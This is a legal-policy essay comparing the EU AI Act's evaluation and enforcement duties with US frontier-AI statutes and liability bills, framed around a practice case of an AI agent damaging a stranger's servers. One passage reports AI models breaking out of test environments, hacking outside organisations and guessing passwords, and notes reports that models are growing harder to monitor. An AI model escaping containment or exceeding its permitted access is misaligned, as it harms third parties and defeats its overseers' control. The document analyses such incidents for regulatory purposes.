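If the developer signed the Code, Appendix 3.5 nearly settles whether it needed the outside evaluation. One exception applies if the new model was no more dangerous than one the developer had already cleared. The other applies if the developer failed to find an evaluator, which it cannot claim if it never looked for one. Neither exception mentions price, so the developer could not argue that the evaluation cost more than it was worth, as it could under Hand's formula.

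The developer might instead argue that the danger was not systemic. This would be convincing if the agent deleted the wrong folder through an ordinary bug, but weak if it broke into the stranger's servers against its instructions. The chapter lists loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks as systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The developer had to commission outside evaluations of those risks regardless of what later happened to the stranger.

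If the developer did not sign, the memo's criteria become more useful. The outside evaluation is available, since two rivals buy it. It is verifiable if the evaluator documents its methods well enough for others to check them, but not if the only evidence is a confidential letter of approval. Proportionality is harder to judge. On the middle estimate of the risk, the evaluation costs too much, but more expensive methods are acceptable under the memo where a risk is as uncertain as this one. The AI Office would also count possible harm to the public across the EU, which the $500 million figure may leave out. The office could reasonably decide that the evaluation was required.

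No company uses the newer test, but the Code's definition doesn't require that. The test is available if the researchers published its source code and a developer can run it on a model of this size. Its cost is unknown, but running a published test is probably much cheaper than commissioning an outside evaluation. Verifiability is the most likely obstacle, since six months is a short time for a second research group to reproduce the results. The test would have a strong claim to be state of the art if a second group had reproduced them before the release, but that claim would be premature if the only evidence was the original paper.

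Even then, the developer might not have had to run this particular test. Its evaluations must be at least state of the art, and several tests may reach that level. Samwald and colleagues also want regulators to recognise alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. But the developer would have to show that its own test was as good, which would be hard if it had never compared the two.

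The Code treats research published *after* release similarly. Measure 7.6 requires a provider to update its Model Report if it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One example is a development that materially improves the state of the art in evaluation. If the paper had appeared six months after release, the developer could not have ignored it while the agent stayed on the market.

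The stranger would not receive any of the fine. But a claimant whose loss the 2024 product liability directive covers could argue that Article 55 is a mandatory safety rule, so a court must presume a defect if the developer broke it. The stranger could also use the AI Office's public complaint tool. As a signatory, the developer would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and serious damage to property within 15 days.

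### Companies choose their own thresholds

Under Measure 4.1, each signatory decides for itself how much systemic risk is acceptable. It defines tiers of risk, mostly by what the model can do, and says which safeguards each tier requires. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The signatory must also leave a safety margin and justify its choices. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable by its own criteria.

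A provider can therefore run the best available tests and still release a dangerous model because its threshold for acceptable risk was too lenient. The process standards for high-risk AI leave a similar gap. The "state of the art" cannot settle where the threshold should be, because research can show how likely a harm is but not how much of it the public should accept.

The AI Office can object to a threshold that the provider has not properly justified. It can also evaluate the model and demand safeguards if it finds a serious systemic risk. These powers let the AI Office review the provider's choice, but it would have to argue that a particular level of risk is too high without having published a threshold of its own. Minimum thresholds for the four named risks, which include harmful manipulation and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, would make that argument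 much easier.

### Secrecy and verification

The memo's third criterion is hard to meet when companies keep their methods and results secret. A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and Model Reports almost entirely unredacted, but it has to publish only summaries, and only as far as they are needed to deal with systemic risk. It may leave sensitive commercial information out of these summaries. Outside experts may therefore have to judge whether an evaluation was state of the art from a page or two of description.

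Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could help someone make one, and developers could train models on public test questions. The register's restricted level would help, as would a public laboratory that repeats a sample of the tests in confidence. Without such measures, other companies and the public would have to take each developer's word for the most important results.

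In an open letter, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The random samples in each Model Report are a modest start, since they let officials see how the model behaved in a test. They do not show which tests the provider left out.

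### Fines under a moving standard

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with turnover of $5 billion could therefore be fined up to $150 million. If the chance of the maximum fine were above about 13%, that alone would justify paying for the $20 million evaluation.

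A developer facing penalties of this size could object, as Rudy Stanko did to Montana's speed law, that the standard is too vague. EU law also requires penalties to have a clear legal basis, and the developer could argue that the forefront of research moves every month and that nobody has published a list of what it contains.

The EU's courts have upheld fines under broadly worded laws before. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (C-194/14 P, 2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped organise cartels in products it did not sell. The firm argued that it could not have foreseen that competition law applied to it. The court answered that a law can be clear enough even if a company needs legal advice to understand it, and that professionals should take special care to assess the risks of what they do.

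That precedent supports fining a developer that ran no serious evaluation at all, but it is less useful in a close case. The consultancy knew it was helping competitors to collude, whereas a developer may honestly believe that its own test is better than a new one that half the field prefers. The Act gives such a developer some protection, because the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. A developer that compared the two tests and recorded sensible reasons for its choice would have a good defence even if the AI Office later disagreed.

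With a dated register, a company could look up what the AI Office expected on the day it released a model, and the AI Office could more easily prove negligence if the company had ignored an entry. The year's grace in Ohio's cybersecurity law would be too long for AI, but a few months' notice before an entry can lead to a fine would be fair. The AI Office would have to make clear that the register is not exhaustive, or companies would ignore newer research until an official added it.

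In doubtful cases, the AI Office can also order a company to make changes before fining it. If the AI Office specifies the missing test in the order, the company knows what it must do from then on, and the order avoids the vagueness that led a court to vacate the FTC's order against LabMD.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, gain access to a model and evaluate it, require safeguards, restrict sales and impose fines, as Stan described in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also impose fines for incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information.

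The first requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed them on 1 September and said they had gone to more than 30 providers. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

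By then the AI Office had a more urgent problem. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of test environments meant to keep them off the internet, and had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, partly by guessing passwords (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

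The Commission toughened its response over the autumn. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. It had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

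On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might be delayed until January (Faisal, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

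Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches these incidents, as Constantin notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's *development*, and that the Code's signatories agreed to manage those risks both before and after release. This answer is stronger if some version of the model was already on the market. The companies may also object to fines for events in July, before the Commission had the power to impose them. The Commission would avoid that objection if it could show that a breach, such as an outdated safety framework, continued after 2 August.

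A first decision might clarify the Code's looser terms more than it clarifies "state of the art". The measure closest to the July incidents, which requires providers to isolate models in secure test environments, falls under "appropriate" security. Agents from three leading developers entered outside systems within a few months, which suggests that the methods providers accepted were not good enough. If so, "appropriate" should mean something better than best practice under the Code's own principles. The questions about external evaluation could test the meaning of "state of the art" more directly, because Appendix 3 requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art methods.

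### Staff and guidance

The AI Office needs technical staff to win such an argument. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, only some of whom worked on the safety of advanced models, while a leading developer employs thousands. The Office has since gained a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. According to the Commission, it can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who advise on evaluation methods and can alert it to systemic risks. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help, including workshops on how each major risk could arise and tools for testing models.

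The drafters of the safety chapter asked for continuous guidance on how to comply as the technology changes, and for emergency updates in rare cases. So far, much of the detailed discussion takes place in the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets the companies that signed. Eder and colleagues describe the Taskforce as a way to tell providers what the state of the art is. Independent researchers also need this information because they would have to supply and check many of the methods. A public register would reach both groups.

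## How American statutes and liability bills define the duty

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on frontier developers, but the governor vetoed it. Since then California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so each company largely sets its own standard. Members of Congress have proposed stricter duties, but Congress had enacted none by early December 2026.

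### The reasonable care clause in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Damage on that scale also counted if a model caused it with little human supervision and the same act by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

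Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol. Following the protocol had to be enough to meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an "unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". The developer also had to take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards, and could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" of safety. The change to "reasonable care" in August 2024 made the duty easier to meet, because a developer can take reasonable care and still have no assurance that its model is safe.

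The bill then listed four things for a court to consider:

1. the quality of the developer's safety protocol
2. how faithfully the developer followed it
3. whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of companies with similarly powerful models
4. how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks.

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive". The third treated custom much as *The T.J. Hooper* does. Having a worse protocol than its rivals would have counted against a developer, but matching careless rivals would not have proved reasonable care. Developers also had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as NIST, though they did not have to follow either. The list did not mention the cost of precautions, but a court would probably have weighed it in judging reasonable care.

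Other clauses would have made a breach easier to prove. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure that investigators could trace harmful actions to the model responsible, which would have especially helped people harmed by models with published weights.

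California's Attorney General would have enforced the duty. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the maximum for later violations was 30%. The penalty applied only if the violation had injured someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. But the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a violation before any of that happened.

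Supporters could fairly answer complaints about the clause by saying that developers already owed such a duty. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the existing Civil Code section that holds people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. Choi welcomed the clause as a step towards judging the people who build AI as well as the technology, but technology leaders opposed the bill.

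AI Frontiers objects more generally that nobody agrees on what "unreasonable risk" means or who should decide, and that small companies cannot afford the lawyers to find out. The point about small companies has little force against SB 1047, whose threshold was $100 million of computing power. The point about uncertainty is stronger because, although developers already faced it in private lawsuits, the bill would have added a public enforcer that did not have to wait for an injured person to sue.

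Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because of its scope. He objected in part that it failed to address smaller developers, according to CIO Dive. The veto is therefore weak evidence that reasonable care is the wrong standard.

### Developers that write their own standard

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The statute also requires the developer to comply with it. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million and it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

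SB 53 contains no general duty of reasonable care, and legislators narrowed the bill further before passing it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that legislators excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and cut the $10 million maximum penalty, which is now $1 million per violation. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

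New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The 2025 version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In 2026 the legislature replaced it with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which is close to California's statute and cuts those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. In its findings, the legislature still hopes that developers will take "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the sections that create duties do not repeat the phrase. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

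The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit to the duty to publish and follow a framework. Both requirements apply to large developers from 1 January 2028. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. The audit shows this only in a limited sense, because the auditor checks whether the company substantially complied with the statute and its own framework, and does not have to judge whether the framework was strict enough.

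All three statutes list topics that a framework must cover. The New York and Illinois statutes list ten, including the capability thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards the developer will then apply, and its use of third parties to assess the risks. But none sets a minimum standard for any topic. A developer could presumably write that it hires outside evaluators when its own staff consider this useful, and would then comply by following its staff's judgment.

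This approach lets a state prove some breaches without expert evidence on reasonable care. If a framework promises an outside evaluation before every release, the Attorney General only has to show that the company released a model without one. But a promise to test models "appropriately" would be as hard to enforce as the FTC's order in *LabMD*.

Developers therefore have a reason to make only a few vague promises. New York and Illinois offer some protection against this by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so journalists and rivals can see what it dropped. The fines are tiny for companies of this size, so embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent.

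The statutes change an injured person's lawsuit less than they might seem to. Illinois and New York expressly bar private individuals from suing over violations. California's statute does not expressly bar these suits, but it reserves civil penalties to the Attorney General, as Wilson Sonsini points out. In New York and Illinois, the new duties also add to existing law without limiting anyone's remedies under it, so a developer that followed its framework perfectly can still lose a negligence case.

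A claimant could argue that a violation is negligence per se, but the doctrine requires a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. These statutes are meant to prevent incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, and most claimants will have suffered much smaller harms.

The published documents should be more useful as evidence. Claimants have so far had to piece together each developer's practices from system cards, but frameworks, the reports released with each new model and the Illinois audit summaries will show what those practices are. The New York legislature also found that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice". A claimant could cite that finding against a company that has no framework, but it would not help prove that the industry runs any particular test.

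### Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, for example when an algorithm screens job applicants. The act also listed documents and assessments that companies had to produce. A company that produced them was presumed to have taken reasonable care, but the Attorney General could rebut that presumption. The act therefore combined an open-ended duty with a detailed list, much like a harmonised standard in the EU.

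The act's reasonable care duty never took effect. The legislature postponed the start date from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced the act with a narrower law on notices and explanations for automated decisions, due to apply from January 2027.

Texas chose a standard based on intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating, so a developer that was only careless has usually not violated it.

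The Texas act gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation in one of several listed ways, including feedback from others and adversarial testing. Following NIST's AI framework or a similar one matters when the company found the violation through an internal review, though lawyers often describe the defence more broadly, as protecting companies that follow the framework. The company also gets 60 days to fix a violation before the Attorney General can sue. The defence rewards companies for looking for violations, as Ramakrishnan wants liability law to do, but the act covers few of the harms he worries about.

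### Proposals in Congress

In September 2026 a group of senators was negotiating a federal "duty of care" for developers of the most capable models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The federal government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The measure would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. Three days later, negotiators still had not published the text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

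The pre-emption clause, which would override state law, could matter more than the duty. Negligence is state law, so if the clause covered court-made duties as well as statutes, people injured in a catastrophe might lose their existing claims. The new federal duty would replace those claims only if Congress also let individuals sue. If the clause covered only state AI statutes, it would displace parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 but leave negligence law in place.

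If the government could block releases, a developer would also learn before release whether the government considered its precautions adequate, as a German nuclear operator does. Courts would then review an official decision on a specific model, which is easier than working out years later what a careful company would have done.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election. At the end of September, President Trump instead announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to safety values, including "layers of controls and audits". Trump called it "morally binding". A claimant might still use the document as evidence that the companies considered such controls feasible.

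Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents that would make both developers and operators civilly and criminally liable, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley announced a plan to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

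Recklessness normally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so it is harder to prove than negligence. A recklessness standard also gives a company more reason not to investigate risks, because constructive knowledge would usually not be enough to make it liable. The bill's criminal provisions address a gap in existing law. The law professor Paul Ohm told Hawley's subcommittee that hacking laws may fail against AI agents because they require proof of intent, a requirement legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

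The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, takes its standard from product liability. It would treat AI systems as products, which would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is one. It would also let injured people and federal and state attorneys general sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings and unreasonably dangerous systems.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties, like the stranger in the practice case, to sue developers when AI agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Trahan had published only a draft when Wu reported on it in October 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

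### Near-strict liability in Rhode Island

Rhode Island's S0358, a 2025 bill that has not become law, would base liability on the AI's conduct rather than the developer's. A developer would be liable to an injured person who was not a user if the same conduct by a human would have been negligent or intentional. AI Frontiers observes that this could make a developer pay even if it had taken considerable care. The bill would also have courts presume that the AI had whatever mental state the claim requires, unless the developer rebutted this. A claimant who alleged fraud, for instance, would not have to prove that a language model intended to deceive.

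The bill goes further than Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, because the developer's precautions would generally be irrelevant.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have changed the rules of proof but not the standard of care. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a company's proven breach of duty and what its AI system did, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. Negligence claims in the EU therefore still depend on national rules of proof.

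### Safe harbours

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have given developers far more protection than Ohio gives to companies with good cybersecurity. A developer that had published a safety protocol, followed it until release, and published a report on the model would have been liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, from certain weapons or from conduct that would be a crime if a person committed it.

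The protocol had to include only a "high-level summary" of matters such as the company's tests and safeguards. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's Code of Practice. Following the Code does not even give a company a presumption of conformity in the EU, so the bill would have given the Code more legal force in Illinois than it has in the EU.

The shield was also backwards, because it would have protected a developer that carelessly caused a billion-dollar disaster but not one that carelessly damaged a single company's servers. It would have made less difference for the very largest disasters, which no company could pay for in full anyway. Still, it is hard to see why a company should keep all its assets after a catastrophe it could have prevented with ordinary care.

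In April 2026 OpenAI endorsed Illinois bill SB 3444, which included a liability shield. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for severe emotional distress, injury or death that their models caused to children. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in May that it did not support the shield in SB 3444. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which has no shield.

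Other proposals would make the protection depend on outside standards or checks. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers that complied with standards set by third parties, but it has not become law. Fathom promotes a version in which the state licenses private "independent verification organisations". Developers could volunteer to have one check their systems, and those that passed would have an advantage in later lawsuits.

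### The measures compared

| Measure | Standard of care | Who enforces | What evidence counts | Effect of compliance | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Attorney General | The developer's protocol, rivals' protocols, test records, audits | Relevant, not conclusive | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow one's own framework | Attorney General | The framework and what the developer did | No state penalty | In force since January 2026 |
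| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Attorney General | The framework, model reports, incident reports | No state penalty; other claims remain | Applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Attorney General | As in New York, plus independent audits | No state penalty; other claims remain | Enacted; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Attorney General | Required documents and assessments | Presumption of reasonable care | Replaced before it took effect |
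| Texas's AI act | No AI built or used for prohibited purposes | Attorney General | Evidence of intent, tests, internal reviews | Defence for companies that find their own violations | In force since January 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability | Attorneys general and injured people | Safer designs, warnings | No automatic protection | Not enacted |
| Rhode Island S0358 | Whether a person who acted like the AI would be liable | Injured people who were not users | The AI's conduct | Generally none | Not enacted |
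| Illinois SB 3444 | No intentional or reckless harm | Injured people | The published protocol and report | No liability for critical harms | Not enacted |

### The practice case under three wordings

Suppose first that SB 1047 had become law and covered the developer's model. The possible loss of $500 million would just reach the bill's threshold for critical harm. The loss would count only if the agent attacked critical infrastructure or, with little supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Accidentally deleting the wrong folder would probably not qualify, but breaking into a network might.

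If the harm qualified, a court would compare the developer's whole protocol with those of its four rivals, so good in-house testing could make up for the missing outside evaluation. The developer could also argue that the evaluation would have cost $20 million and reduced expected loss by only $7.5 million. The Attorney General would answer that a company that has never measured a risk properly cannot rely on its own estimate. Either side could win, but a developer that had spent $1 billion on training would risk a $100 million penalty. If the evaluation would have avoided that penalty, a chance of losing of about 20% would be enough to justify its cost.

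Under SB 315, from 2028, whether the developer broke the law depends on what it promised in its framework. A $500 million loss is below the statute's threshold for a catastrophic risk, so the framework might not cover it. But if the framework promised an outside evaluation of every new model, the developer broke the law by skipping it, whatever happened to the servers. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, a twentieth of the evaluation's cost. If the framework promised only in-house tests and the developer ran them, it did not violate the statute. The developer would have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and the stranger could use that disclosure in an ordinary negligence suit.

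If the Rhode Island bill covers the model, the developer would have to pay for the damage even if it had bought the evaluation. The stranger was not a user, and a person who wrecked someone else's servers would usually be at least negligent. The stranger would therefore need to prove only the damage and that the agent caused it.

The newer test makes little difference under any of the three. SB 1047 directed developers to consider best practices, and a test that no company uses is hardly a best practice, though a court could ask whether a rigorous investigation would have included it. SB 315 requires the test only if the framework does. The test is irrelevant to liability under the Rhode Island bill.

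### Arguments for each kind of wording

A clause that requires only "reasonable care" adapts to new technology without an amendment. Ohm made this argument for the common law, which has applied old principles to new machines for centuries. Critics usually reply that companies cannot tell in advance what the clause requires, and AI Frontiers adds that companies would have to guess separately in each state. Factors like those in SB 1047 reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it, because they specify what a court should consider but not how much care is enough.

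Legislators could respond by raising the standard of care. Innkeepers and transport companies have traditionally owed their customers "utmost care", and some writers would hold AI developers to the same standard. Choi doubts that courts can distinguish such degrees of care and warns that the highest could become strict liability. Raising the standard will not help if nobody can say what reasonable care requires of a developer.

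With a detailed list, a company knows what to do and an auditor can check whether it did it. Some items stay useful for years, such as SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down promptly, but lists of tests become outdated much faster. AI Frontiers warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without becoming safer. The framework statutes avoid outdated lists by letting each company write its own, but this makes the paperwork problem worse because the company also chooses what it has to show.

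Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Strict liability compensates injured people without a long dispute about testing methods, and it should push developers to use what they know about reducing harm. Choi replies that this second benefit depends on developers knowing how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. If they don't, strict liability only makes it more expensive to release AI. Choi accepts that people who think AI is not ready for release may want that. The Rhode Island bill is a sensible compromise for strangers, who never agreed to the risk and get no direct benefit from the agent, but it gives developers no guidance on preventing future accidents.

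Supporters of safe harbours argue that companies will invest more in safety if they know what legal protection they will get in return. This only works if the required precautions are good, and there is little agreement on which AI precautions are. A complete shield from liability would also prevent a court from finding, as Hand did with the tugboats, that a whole industry had been too slow to adopt available precautions.

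A rebuttable presumption, like the one in Colorado's original act, would be safer. A developer that passed an independent check would be presumed to have used reasonable care, but a claimant could still show that the check had missed an obvious danger. Private verifiers would find it difficult to stay independent if developers could choose among them, because a strict verifier might lose customers. The Illinois rule against fees that depend on the result would not prevent this, since a developer could hire a more lenient auditor the following year.
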